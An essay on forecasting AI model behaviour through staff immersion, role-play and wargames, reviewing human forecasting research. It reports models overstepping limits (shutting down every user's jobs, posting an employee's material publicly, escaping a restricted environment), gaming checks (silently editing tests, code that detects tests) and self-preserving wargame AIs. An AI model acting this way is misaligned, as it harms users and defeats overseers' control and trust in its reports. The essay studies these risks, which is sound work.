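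The most worrying behaviour appeared only once employees were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it shut down all similar jobs belonging to every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another incident, it posted an employee's code-related material on a public web page against the employee's wishes. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not known the level of risk when it first allowed internal use. It later concluded that the 24-hour check put too little pressure on the model in long tasks, involved too few people to cover the variety of real work, and encouraged testers to focus on blatant failures.

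This supports long and varied use more strongly than it supports human intuition. Automated monitoring found many of the incidents, including attempts to get around restrictions, which occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, so few individual users would have seen one. Staff did notice that the final version often pressed on with a task when it should have waited for help, a milder habit that Anthropic thinks resembles the rare reckless actions. A participant who sees a mild habit like this can write down a forecast of what it would look like with more access and higher stakes. Anthropic had also seen loosely similar cheating in training, but couldn't tell how it would carry over to real use.

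OpenAI had a similar experience with a model built to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed failures the company's existing tests had not covered. In one exercise, the model was told to post its results only to a company messaging channel, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment, then posted the results on the public site. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action alone. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI has reported no serious breach in the several weeks after it restored access.

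Hands-on use added less for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for the model lists staff complaints about a condescending tone and overconfident claims followed by theatrical retractions. An automated audit also found a slightly more condescending tone. None of the themes was wholly new compared with earlier models, and Anthropic notes that some of the feedback didn't match its attempts to measure the same things. Those mismatches could be false alarms or measurement faults, and Anthropic gives no count of either.

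The company also asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the card with internal discussions. The review concluded that the draft's section on pilot use understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and then withdrew them. Anthropic revised the draft in response, but the episode shows that some of what a company learns from using its own model can be missing from what it publishes.

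Staff impressions already influence serious decisions. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi argued that formal tests of that earlier Anthropic model no longer revealed much, and criticised the company for relying on an employee survey when its usual methods could not rule out a higher level of risk from automated AI research. In November 2026, Mills reported warnings from more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Some described tests in which the systems had been difficult or at times impossible to control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*. Warnings like these deserve investigation because the people giving them may have seen things outsiders can't. But without a record of earlier warnings, outsiders can't tell whether these companies' employees are more like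 the testers at Laboratory A or Laboratory B.

### How immersion goes wrong

Testers tend to look for the problems their instructions describe. Anthropic's security specialists tried to provoke theft during the 24-hour check, but the trouble came from ordinary engineering tasks. Knowing the rules well doesn't guarantee that testers will catch a problem either, since OpenAI's testers knew the Model Spec thoroughly and it explicitly discourages sycophancy. An organiser can give some participants no brief beyond noting anything they would find odd in a colleague.

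People also get used to a model. Someone who tries every version may not notice a gradual change, because each version differs only slightly from the one before. Comparing the newest version with one from six months ago, or bringing in a person who has used neither, makes such a change easier to see. Familiarity with older models can also mislead staff about what a new one will do. OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped when they ran into a restriction, so an engineer who had worked with them for years might have confidently predicted that the long-running model would stop too.

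Employees' use also differs from the public's. They know they are testing a model, they often use it for programming, and few are likely to ask it whether to leave a marriage. OpenAI admitted after the GPT-4o failure that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been one of its main concerns. OpenAI also found that the memory feature, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations, sometimes made sycophancy worse. A tester with a new account has no such history. Participants could build some by using one account for the whole week and bringing it real decisions they are unsure about, but a week can't reproduce months of a lonely person's conversations.

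Finally, a few striking replies can dominate someone's beliefs about a model, much as a single answer changed people's expectations in the experiments by Vafa and colleagues. A participant who receives one cruel message will remember it better than 300 dull ones. Before drawing any conclusion, they should rerun the conversation from the point just before that reply. If 50 new attempts produce nothing similar, the true rate in that situation is probably below about 6%. A rate near that limit may still be too high for a public release, so the next step is a larger test.

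## Role-play: having people act as the model

Immersion familiarises people only with the situations they encounter with the model. Role-play lets a team explore a situation before the model is finished, or one that would be slow or risky to set up for real. The session produces a list of things the model might do, with a reason for each, and the team then estimates how likely each one is. These estimates may or may not be more accurate than ones made without role-play.

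### Running a session

Someone who will not be playing writes a packet for the players. It contains only what the model would have at that moment: its standing instructions, the conversation so far, the files it can open and the tools it can use. It leaves out the purpose of the exercise and what the team is worried about.

The packet also states what the model's training rewarded. For a coding assistant, it might read: "Work scored higher when all the tests passed. A grader who saw only the final summary preferred it to be short and confident." The organiser should describe rewards like this rather than assign goals such as "you want the tests to pass at any cost". Training makes a model more likely to do what scored well, but that doesn't mean the model pursues high scores, and a player told that it does will hardly consider anything else.

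The players work in separate rooms from identical packets so that they don't influence each other. At each step they write down the options they considered, their choice, their reason, and the line of the packet that supports the reason. Citing the line takes a few seconds and catches many mistakes. For example, a player who admits an error "because my manager would find out anyway" has no line to cite, and is probably predicting their own behaviour rather than the model's (self-projection).

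Players should use the real tools and see real results wherever possible. A colleague can play the user from a short brief about what the user wants and knows. The session then simulates an interaction, because the player's second decision depends on how the colleague reacted to the first.

Afterwards, each player privately forecasts what the real model would do. The organiser should record these forecasts separately from the players' choices in the role-play, because a player can choose an option while acting as the model and still think the real model would rarely choose it.

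### A task with contradictory tests

Suppose a developer wants to know what its coding assistant does when a task is impossible. The instructions in the player's packet are to write a function that rounds prices to whole pounds, get all twelve tests to pass and report when finished, without asking unnecessary questions. One test requires £2.50 to round to £3, and another, added a year later, requires it to round to £2. The packet doesn't mention the conflict. The player can edit every file, including the tests, and run the tests as often as they like. The user is at lunch and can't answer questions. All the files are copies, so nothing the player does can cause harm.

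Before the session, the team agrees on forecasts for four outcomes and leaves 10% for anything else. Ten people then play.

| What the player does | Reason a player might write | Forecast before | Players | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops and asks which test is right | No code can satisfy both | 50% | 2 | 35% |
| Gets eleven tests to pass and reports that the twelfth fails | The user wants as much as possible done by the end of lunch | 20% | 3 | 25% |
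| Changes one test and says so | The older test looks out of date | 10% | 2 | 15% |
| Changes one test and doesn't mention it | The user asked for passing tests, and short reports scored well | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Something else: writes code that recognises which test is running and returns the answer it expects | All the tests pass and the test files are untouched | 10% | 2 | 15% |

The last column comes from a simple formula:

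forecast after = (w × p₀ + k) / (w + n)

Here p₀ is the earlier forecast, k is the number of players who chose the option, n is the total number of players, and w is the weight the team gives its earlier forecast, measured in players. With w set to 10, the forecast for stopping to ask becomes (10 × 0.5 + 2) / 20, or 35%. The formula counts each player as one run of the real model, which gives the players' choices generous weight. A more sceptical team could set w to 40, and the forecast would fall only from 50% to 44%. Nobody knows the right value in advance, but after several exercises the team can work out which value would have given the best Brier scores.

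The bottom row is the most useful result. The team had set aside 10% for surprises, but nobody had thought of code that recognises the tests. An automated check that looked only for failing tests and edited test files would have counted such a run as a success. The team now knows to look for such code, even if the 15% forecast turns out to be far too high.

Then the user comes back from lunch and asks, "Great, any problems?" The player who quietly changed a test has to decide whether to admit it. If she replies that everything went smoothly, the team can write another scorable question: "When the model has changed a test without saying so, how often will it admit this if the user asks about problems?" Someone writing a questionnaire could easily miss this question because it comes up only after a particular earlier choice.

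The developer could skip the players here and run the model 200 times. It should do that as well, and this is a good practice case because doing so is easy. The team can find out the same day how well its players imitate this model, before it relies on them for situations that are harder to stage.

### Games in which the AI is one player among many

The best-known exercises in which someone acts as an AI are wargames about the future of the world. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and superhuman systems arrive by the end of 2027. According to its *About Us* page, the organisation has run a tabletop exercise based on the scenario more than 30 times. Between 8 and 14 people play for four hours, starting when an American company has built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. Past players include researchers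 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most games end with the development of superintelligence, which sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes doesn't. A few games have escalated to a world war.

Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, played the AI in one of these games and described it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. A dozen people took part. Others played the US President and his chief of staff, and one man represented everybody who works on AI safety. Each half-hour round stood for a few months, during which Adler's character grew more capable, including at training its own successors. A dice roll set the AI's values. It wasn't evil, but it would put its own preservation ahead of doing right by humanity if it had to choose.

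Adler's thinking changed because he saw the situation from inside the role, which he writes gave him a perspective on "what it's like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI". He also admits that he isn't a superintelligence and that his plans were "probably all worse" than a real one's. An absorbing afternoon in the role could well change someone's mind, but nobody could check Adler's moves against the AI he was playing, so his new views may be more or less accurate than his old ones.

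Zvi Mowshowitz played OpenAI's chief executive in an earlier game by Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, and wrote about it on his blog in *AI #92*. His group reached a good ending, but only because the dice had given the AIs good values. He hadn't focused more on making the AIs safe because he didn't think his character would have. He learned how strongly the players were drawn to trusting the AIs, even though everyone would lose if the AIs were misaligned. He thought the AIs were the hardest role to play.

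### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is an older game that grew out of role-plays researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page from the Cambridge centre where much of the work took place, says the game is meant to let decision-makers test their assumptions and better understand what AI could lead to. In the standard version, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, they commit to their actions without knowing what the others have chosen. No team plays the AI, and a dice roll helps decide whether the most advanced systems turn out to be safe.

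*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, four of them for AI companies. The review is based on the memories of the three senior facilitators, collected in a structured exercise run by a specialist in eliciting expert judgement. They recall that most players deceived their rivals, and that in quite a few games the side losing the race attacked the leader. No team delayed deploying a transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Some players paused development earlier, and their games often went better.

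The facilitators say that running the games made them more worried about a war over AI and more convinced that a good outcome depends on agreements between states. To shake players' assumptions, they had made AI progress in the game faster than they themselves expected, and real progress turned out closer to the game than to their expectations. This accidental success supports trying out extreme assumptions, but it did not come from the players' acting. The game was less successful at anticipating which companies would matter. It concentrated on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, while much of the most innovative work came from small start-ups.

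In *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), Axios reported that the project supports growing alarm about runaway competition leading to reckless adoption of unsafe technology. The games are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because their designers set them up to resemble a race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators also designed the game and co-wrote the review, and that the players were mostly young, well-educated and affluent people from Europe and North America. The review's account of how the game changed players' beliefs is based on the facilitators' impressions, although a separate study with surveys and interviews was under way.

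Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players became more confident over the years in portraying different actors, but it isn't clear that the confident portrayals were accurate. Even American players struggled to switch quickly between playing presidents of different parties. People who find that difficult will probably also struggle to play a language model.

### World events or one particular model

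All these games explore how governments, companies and the public might respond to powerful AI. So does RAND's *Infinite Potential*, in which participants act as a committee of senior US officials advising the president on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The AI in such games is imaginary, with abilities set by a scenario and values set by dice or the organiser, so nobody can run it afterwards to check whether the player portrayed it accurately.

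Role-play about one particular model starts from that model's actual instructions, tools and training record, and the team can compare the players' choices with the model's. Its scope is also much narrower. The coding session yields no predictions about China, but a developer could learn from it within a day that its assistant cheats on impossible tests. World-event games can still suggest situations to a developer, such as two officials giving the same model conflicting orders in an emergency, but they provide no evidence about what an existing model would do in those situations.

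It is unclear whether any developer has published an account of people role-playing its own model. The accounts of testing by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic discussed so far describe people attacking, using and auditing models, but never acting as them. The closest technique they describe is an auditing method that reverses the roles by having a model write the user's messages.

### When the player stops resembling the model

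Some players act like a film villain, making speeches about human weakness or choosing the most dramatic option when a dull one would serve the same purpose. Their written reasons help expose this, because nothing in a packet about rounding prices would support a plan to seize the company's servers. Confusion about the role makes the problem worse. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, an essay by a game designer, describes a test of The Endgame, a game for about 40 people, with three playing "The AI". Some players couldn't tell whether this meant an independent superintelligence or people misusing a powerful model.

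An organiser should be careful about dismissing melodramatic choices, though, because models learn from human writing, which includes a lot of fiction about evil machines. The GPT-4o model trained on insecure code did propose leading Nazis as dinner guests, and a strict organiser would have crossed that out as bad acting if a player had suggested it. It is better to keep such a choice, mark it as unsupported by the packet and give it a low probability.

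Players also use knowledge that the model lacks. If they know the exercise is about impossible tests, they will look for a contradiction in the first minute, while the model would find it only by working on the task. Their notes then show suspicion before anything suspicious has happened. The organiser can reduce this by giving each player three tasks, only one of which contains a conflict. Adler's game had a similar weakness. The AI Futures Project thanks him for reviewing the text of *AI 2027*, so he probably knew its predictions about how a rogue AI would behave, and these may have influenced how he played his character.

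The opposite problem is that players can't imitate abilities beyond human ones. A contributor to the online discussion *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recalls a game in which the players shut down a rogue AI by unplugging servers around the world. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players lost because they largely agreed at the end that it would find some way to expand its power, perhaps one "we'd never even think of". Once a player writes "it would find a way", the role-play has stopped producing forecasts. That belief may be reasonable, but the players could have held it before the game, and acting out the story didn't test it.

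This limit already affects exercises about existing models. A player without security skills, acting as the OpenAI model that found a way out of its restricted environment, would have given up and reported the obstacle, and the team might have concluded that the model would do the same. Giving the role to a security specialist, or to several people with more time than the other players, would narrow the gap in ability between player and model. One reader of the game designer's essay suggested letting an online crowd play the AI. People also find it hard to imitate a model's odd mistakes, since few players would think of confusing dates as Bing did over the *Avatar* film.

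The facilitator can also steer the result. In The Endgame, players could attempt almost anything, and the game master decided what worked. A reader who had played both that game and the AI Futures exercise felt that quick improvised rulings limited both games, and wished they could simulate players' creative strategies accurately. Decisions made before the game can also steer the result. Mowshowitz noticed that his game depended heavily on when certain abilities, such as superhuman persuasion, were assumed to emerge. A team can check for steering by having two facilitators run the same session separately. If players choose to edit the tests under one facilitator and never under the other, the result reflects the facilitators more than the model.

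Real tools remove much of this problem, because a test passes or fails whatever the facilitator thinks. Where there are no real tools, the facilitator can list the possible outcomes with probabilities and pick one at random. *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI* describes a program called grim that works this way. One language model generates possible outcomes for a player's action and gives each a weight, the program picks one at random, and another language model works it into the story. The weights are still guesses, but the players can see and dispute them.

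According to the same article, human players forget important possibilities or don't know which actions would be reasonable. George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) adds that human role-play is expensive, hard to scale and open to the biases of individual analysts. It also reports on a NATO wargame about the Arctic that tried using an AI as the adversary. A developer could similarly have an AI play the user. The obvious AI to play the model is the model itself, but that would make the exercise an ordinary test.

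### Drawing the model's goals at random

Rolling dice for the AI's goals helps most with players' tendency to make the AI a villain. Players can't decide that the AI is evil because that makes a better story, and they will sometimes have to work out how a well-meaning AI would behave under pressure. Rolling also prevents the facilitator from choosing goals that lead to a favourite lesson. It reduces self-projection a little, since the values players receive may differ from their own, though they still pursue those values as a person would.

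Choosing a player's goals by dice leaves the other failures in place. The player still knows what the exercise is about and is no cleverer than before, and the facilitator still decides whether the plan succeeds.

Rolling dice to choose the AI's goals also requires someone to assume how likely each set of goals is. Suppose players do something harmful in 60% of sessions when the AI puts its own survival first, and in 5% when it has good values. If the dice make the two equally likely, the overall rate of harm is 32.5%. If only one roll in ten produces the self-preserving AI, the rate is 10.5%, even though the players behave the same way. A team should therefore report a separate forecast for each set of goals, and look at the model's actual behaviour for evidence of which set fits it.

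For an existing model, it makes more sense to vary the account of what training taught it. In the coding exercise, some players' packets could say the assistant has learned to follow instructions to the letter, others that it has learned to please the user, and others that it has learned to get tests to pass. The organiser should assign these versions in rotation instead of rolling a die. With six versions and five sessions, rolling would leave a 40% chance that a given version never came up, and that version may be the best description of the model.

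## Whether role-play makes predictions more accurate

No published study seems to have tested whether acting as an AI model helps people predict what the model will do. Two papers come fairly close. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people saw three examples of a simple scripted agent playing a computer game and the first 19 moves of a new one, then predicted the next five moves. This tests what people learn from watching an agent, which is closer to immersion than to role-play. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) reverses the roles by having a language model play a particular person in a game about entrusting money to another player. It tests whether the model's forecasts of its own choices match what it then does.

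The evidence on role-play comes from people predicting other people. The most favourable results come from Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School. They had groups of students act out real disputes, and the groups often reached the same decision as the real parties. Experiments in which people only imagined another person's view have been much less encouraging.

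### Acting out real conflicts

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) compares three ways of predicting how eight real conflicts ended. Some students read a description of a conflict and picked the most likely decision from a list, using only their own judgement. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, answered the same questions. Other students acted out the conflict in groups, and Green counted each group's decision as a forecast, a method he calls simulated interaction.

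The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, the attempted takeover of an American telephone company, and a quarrel over the water of the Euphrates that brought Iraq and Syria close to war in 1975. Green disguised names and details, and excluded anyone who identified the real event. Each list had three to six options. For a dispute between American football players and team owners over revenue, the options were no strike, or a strike that affected only preseason games, less than half of the regular season, or at least half of it. The players struck for most of the season.

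*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002), an earlier study of six conflicts, describes how the role-plays worked. Each player read a description of one role and adopted it before reading about the conflict. In the nurses' dispute, a group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. They wore name badges, could hold private meetings, and could improvise if they stayed in character and kept to the facts they had read. If the two sides had not agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help, because a new employment law had a similar effect at the time of the real dispute. Most groups took between 45 minutes and an hour. Afterwards, the players chose the option that matched their group's decision, or the one they thought the group would have reached with more time.

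The table shows the percentage of forecasts that were correct in the 2005 study, which includes the data from earlier ones.

| Conflict | Guessing | Students' own judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over public funding | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
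| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in a new steel plant | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria's water dispute | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The game theorists did no better than the students who used their own judgement, and neither group did much better than guessing. (*Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, a working-paper version by Green (2004), gives 32% for the students.) Simulated interaction was the most accurate method in all eight conflicts. If it were no better than asking game theorists, it would have an even chance of beating them in each conflict, and a 1 in 256 chance of beating them in all eight.

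One role-play isn't enough, though. In the artists' protest and the telephone takeover, most groups reached the wrong decision. Green got better results by running ten or more groups for each conflict and taking their most common decision. That decision was right in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common answer was right in three.

The groups' decisions can also be used to estimate a rough probability. Armstrong and a colleague had earlier studied a negotiation over journal royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley. Role-play gave a 42% chance that the parties would cancel their contract, while people using their own judgement gave 12%. The parties did cancel. Both methods had given an agreement a higher probability, but role-play had a Brier score of 0.34 and judgement had one of 0.77, where lower is better.

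These results surprised people. Before giving talks, Green asked 77 academics, students, managers and others how accurate they expected each method to be. Their median answers were 30% for students' judgement, 40% for simulated interaction and 50% for game theorists. A team that runs a role-play may therefore not believe the result. When New Zealand split up its state electricity generator in 1999, a rival company had its executives role-play the managers of the generating companies. The behaviour in the role-play was so unlike what the executives expected of the market that they ignored the result. One of the company's managers later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future". This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the role-play would have seemed more prophetic in hindsight.

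### How much weight Green's results can bear

Green acknowledges that eight conflicts is a small sample. He and Armstrong also chose the conflicts, and researchers may prefer ones with surprising endings, which would put anyone relying on judgement at a disadvantage. Green tested for this by comparing the four conflicts that game theorists found easiest with the four they found hardest. Simulated interaction made 49% fewer errors than the game theorists in the easy half and 45% fewer in the hard half, so its advantage did not depend on difficult cases. He had also picked the three newest conflicts to suit game theorists. Their accuracy rose to 39% on those, but simulated interaction reached 63%.

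In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) replied to other objections reviewers had raised to the 2002 study. He recalculated the results five times, leaving out a different conflict each time, and role-play still removed 42% to 54% of the game theorists' errors. Reviewers also worried that the researchers' hopes had influenced the participants. Armstrong answered that people in experiments mostly want to look good. The game theorists had the strongest reason to try hard because they had given their names.

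That answer does not cover Green himself, who probably knew how most of the conflicts had ended when he wrote the descriptions and briefed the players. A writer who knows the ending can unintentionally stress the facts that led to it. But the students who relied on their own judgement read the same descriptions and did little better than guessing, so any hints would have had to help only the role-players. Using a facilitator who didn't know the outcomes would remove the doubt.

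Role-players also spent longer on each conflict than the students who judged alone, and each of their forecasts took several people, but neither difference explains much of the gap in accuracy. Game theorists who spent 40 minutes or more on a forecast were right 30% of the time, and those who spent less were right 34% of the time. Pooling more individual opinions wouldn't have helped in the artists' protest, where 95% of students chose a wrong answer.

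A more serious weakness is that one small group of researchers produced nearly all the evidence. Armstrong had collected 119 of the 158 role-play forecasts in the 2002 study. He also writes that he expected reviewers to reject Green's paper, so he got the editor's permission to tell Green that the journal would accept it if Green responded reasonably to any substantive concerns. Armstrong was open about this arrangement, but it made peer review a weaker check than usual. Green wrote in 2005 that he could find no comparison of these methods except his own and Armstrong's, and no independent replication seems to have appeared since.

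The results also concern conflicts between parties, while developers often want to know what a model will do alone. The 2002 study included one case without an opposing side, in which students played the board of a drug company in conflict with its customers. They were right 76% of the time, compared with 34% for judgement, but the game theorists did better. Armstrong left this case out of his main comparison because no opponents interacted, and Green left it out in 2005. Of all the cases, it is the closest to a model working alone, though it still involved several board members arguing with each other.

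Role-play probably helps people forecast how others will settle a conflict, but the true benefit could easily be much smaller than the doubling in Green's table.

### Imagining another view without acting it out

Role-play takes time and people, so a developer may prefer to ask each engineer to think about a situation from the model's point of view. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, tested this shortcut on human conflicts. They asked 27 postgraduate students at a naval school, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year undergraduates to think about each party's point of view and then predict the parties' decisions. Across nine conflicts, the experts were right 31% of the time and the undergraduates 33%, compared with 28% for guessing and 60% for simulated interaction, a form of role-play.

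The published abstract of *Role Thinking* calls this a "small improvement", while the abstract in the University of Pennsylvania's repository calls it a "lack of improvement". The second description is fairer because each group made about 100 forecasts, and luck alone typically moves an accuracy figure based on that many by four or five percentage points.

Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, tested the same idea in 25 experiments. They first described some of their tests to 336 online workers, and 68% predicted that people would score higher if they took the other person's perspective. In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers. They named the emotion in a photograph of a face, a pair of eyes or a posture, told real smiles from fake ones, or decided whether someone in a video was lying. The researchers told half of them to adopt the other person's perspective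 "as if you were that person" and gave a control group no special instructions.

Participants told to take the other person's perspective reported considering it more than the control group did, but they were less accurate, by 0.26 standard deviations on average. With that gap, a randomly chosen perspective-taker would be more accurate than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 43% of the time. Few of the individual experiments showed a clear drop in accuracy, and one test with smiles showed a clear improvement, so the results are better evidence that perspective-taking doesn't help than that it does harm. Experiments with friends, couples and people who had just met found no consistent benefit either. Perspective-taking sometimes made people more confident.

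An earlier experiment by other researchers seemed to show that taking a partner's perspective in a money game made people better at telling generous partners from selfish ones. But the partners were imaginary, and the researchers decided which of them counted as generous.

Eyal and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing bias from accuracy. Taking another's perspective made people rely less on their own, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. Relying less on one's own perspective can even make predictions worse. In a 1987 study of married couples, people would have predicted their spouse's preferences better by assuming that the spouse agreed with them about everything, because couples tend to agree. Similarly, an engineer might stop assuming that an AI model is as generous as she is and still not know how generous it is.

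Perspective-taking can also introduce errors. Epley and others found that negotiators who took their opponent's perspective overestimated how selfish the opponent would be. A team trying to think like a dangerous model could similarly overestimate how badly the model would behave, especially if everyone knows the exercise is about danger.

In their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues let some participants learn the other person's views through conversation, and this perspective-getting did make their predictions more accurate. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people infer what others think, also recommends getting the other person's perspective directly as the most widely effective method. It adds that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using a method that works, which is a reason to distrust participants' reports that an exercise taught them a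 lot.

People can learn about each other by talking partly because they know their own opinions. A language model's description of itself is less useful, since the models tested in *Strangers to Themselves* predicted their own behaviour poorly. Developers can learn more by watching what the model does.

These experiments don't necessarily contradict Green's. Someone who imagines another person's view has only the information they started with, but a role-player also sees how other people react. A student who plays a manager may plan to offer the nurses a small raise, then discover that the offer makes them angry. This would explain why simulated interaction did so much better than role thinking on the same conflicts, although neither study tested the explanation directly.

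### Imagined events seem more likely

An exercise can change people's forecasts even when it teaches them nothing. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did. Carter won, so the same exercise made one group's forecasts more accurate and the other's less accurate.

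The usual explanation is that people judge an event to be likely if it comes to mind easily. Imagining an event that is hard to picture can therefore make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, asked students to imagine catching an illness. Those who imagined familiar symptoms such as headaches thought they were more likely to catch it, but those who imagined vague, unfamiliar symptoms thought they were less likely to. Role-play could distort a team's forecasts in both directions. Players may overestimate the chance that a model will scheme like a character in a film, because that is easy to act, and may decide that a strange, inhuman failure won't happen because they struggled to act it out.

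Imagining scenarios in detail can make even experts overestimate how likely they are. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock (2005) had specialists work through detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada. They found so many scenarios plausible that their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The effect was stronger among experts who drew on many different ideas, even though they were generally better forecasters. An organiser who picks open-minded people for a role-play may therefore be picking the people most affected by vivid stories.

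One way to check for this inflation is to have participants give separate probabilities, before and after the exercise, for a complete set of outcomes, of which exactly one must happen. If acting out five outcomes raises each forecast by five points, the total rises from 100% to 125%, and the extra 25 points can't reflect anything the team learned about the model. Asking participants to make the total 100% again forces them to say which outcomes have become less likely. This correction won't fix a forecast that rose only because its outcome made a better story.

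Many companies use a related exercise called the premortem. A team imagines that its project has already failed, and each member writes down reasons for the failure (Klein 2007, *Performing a Project Premortem*). An AI developer might ask its staff to imagine that a newspaper has just reported something shocking about a model they released six months ago, and to explain what the model did.

Much of the support for premortems comes from Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). *Back to the Future* reports that people gave longer explanations, with more reasons based on specific events, when they treated an outcome as certain instead of possible. Klein's article describes this research as showing a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify the correct reasons for future outcomes. That goes beyond what the experiments measured, because a longer explanation isn't necessarily more accurate.

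*Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) tested the exercise itself. Participants reviewed a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic, and a premortem lowered their confidence in it more than other ways of criticising it did. The study didn't establish whether the plan would have worked, so we can't tell whether the lower confidence was justified. Both findings suggest using a premortem to collect situations worth testing, but they don't show that participants can say afterwards how likely those situations are.

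### From playing people to playing models

Green's students had much in common with the people they played. Probably few of them had run a steel company or led a union, but they all knew what it is like to feel cheated or to want to save face. The real nurses went on strike because they were angry that management had offered them much less than it had given junior doctors. A student playing a nurse can read about that offer and feel some of the same anger, without any theory of how nurses think. If this is why simulated interaction works, a person playing a language model may react in the wrong ways.

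*Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) advises that players should be "somewhat similar" to the people they represent. Green's results suggest that the resemblance needn't be close. For eight groups in the steel-plant conflict, he gave the chairman's role to students who considered themselves natural leaders, and the financial and planning roles to those who were good with numbers. Five of these groups reached the real decision, as did five of the nine groups with randomly assigned roles. This is encouraging for a company that can't find closely matched players, but there were few groups and all the players were human.

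The main argument that people can play models well enough is that models learn from human writing, which includes many accounts of how people bargain, apologise and make excuses. Developers then train them to act as a helpful assistant, a part that a person can also play. The insecure-code experiment even suggests that a model can behave like a consistent character. Someone asked to play an assistant who secretly sabotages its users might well have made it malicious in situations unrelated to code, although this is easy to say now that the result is known.

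People may also be able to predict what a model will do when the situation leaves it few choices. If two tests contradict each other, anyone working on the code can ask for help, report the failure, change a test or cheat. Players can find these options without thinking like the model, as long as they take the task seriously and have the necessary skill.

Role-play may not make predictions more accurate, because a model that learns from human writing doesn't necessarily make human choices. People in the GPT-4o experiment expected the model to share their preferences, but its average choices were often far from theirs. Later training can widen the gap by rewarding behaviour that few people would show, such as writing code that detects a test. Players who read a description of those rewards still have human habits, such as getting bored, worrying about what colleagues will think and remembering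 the purpose of the exercise.

A developer also needs to forecast how often a model will behave in a certain way, whereas the forecasts Green tested only had to name the one decision made in each conflict. A model may face the same situation thousands of times and behave badly in 1% of them. Even if ten players imitated it perfectly, the chance that any of them would show the behaviour would be less than 10%. The share of players who choose an option is therefore a poor estimate of how often a rare behaviour occurs, and nobody has shown that it is a good estimate for common behaviours.

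On balance, the case against role-play is stronger when the goal is to predict how often a model will do something. Role-play is more likely to be useful for finding things a model might do, because the team can test an unexpected possibility even if only one player in ten thinks of it. This use still needs to be compared with having people list ideas for the same amount of time, since Green measured accuracy and did not test whether role-play produces better ideas.

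The human evidence applies most directly to role-playing the people who use the model. A chatbot's conversation with a lonely user depends on what the user says after each reply, and a person playing that user can feel flattered, hurt or reluctant to leave. Several players given the same description may take the conversation in directions that no engineer would have written into a test. If the model already exists, it can supply its own replies, so nobody has to guess them.

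## Testing the predictions on the model itself

The most direct way to check a forecast is to set up the situation and run the model in it. The team forecast that the coding assistant, when given contradictory tests, would write code that detects the tests in 15% of runs. A few hundred runs would show whether that figure was about right.

Staging a situation doesn't show how often users will put the model in it, or what the model does in situations nobody listed. Developers can now run a new model on hundreds of thousands of realistic conversations before release, which helps with both problems. This may also reduce the need for immersion and role-play.

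### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation gives a new model conversations that people had with an older one. Williams and colleagues, whose pre-registered forecasts came from this method, describe five steps:

1. Sample conversations with the current model, pick a user message in each, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
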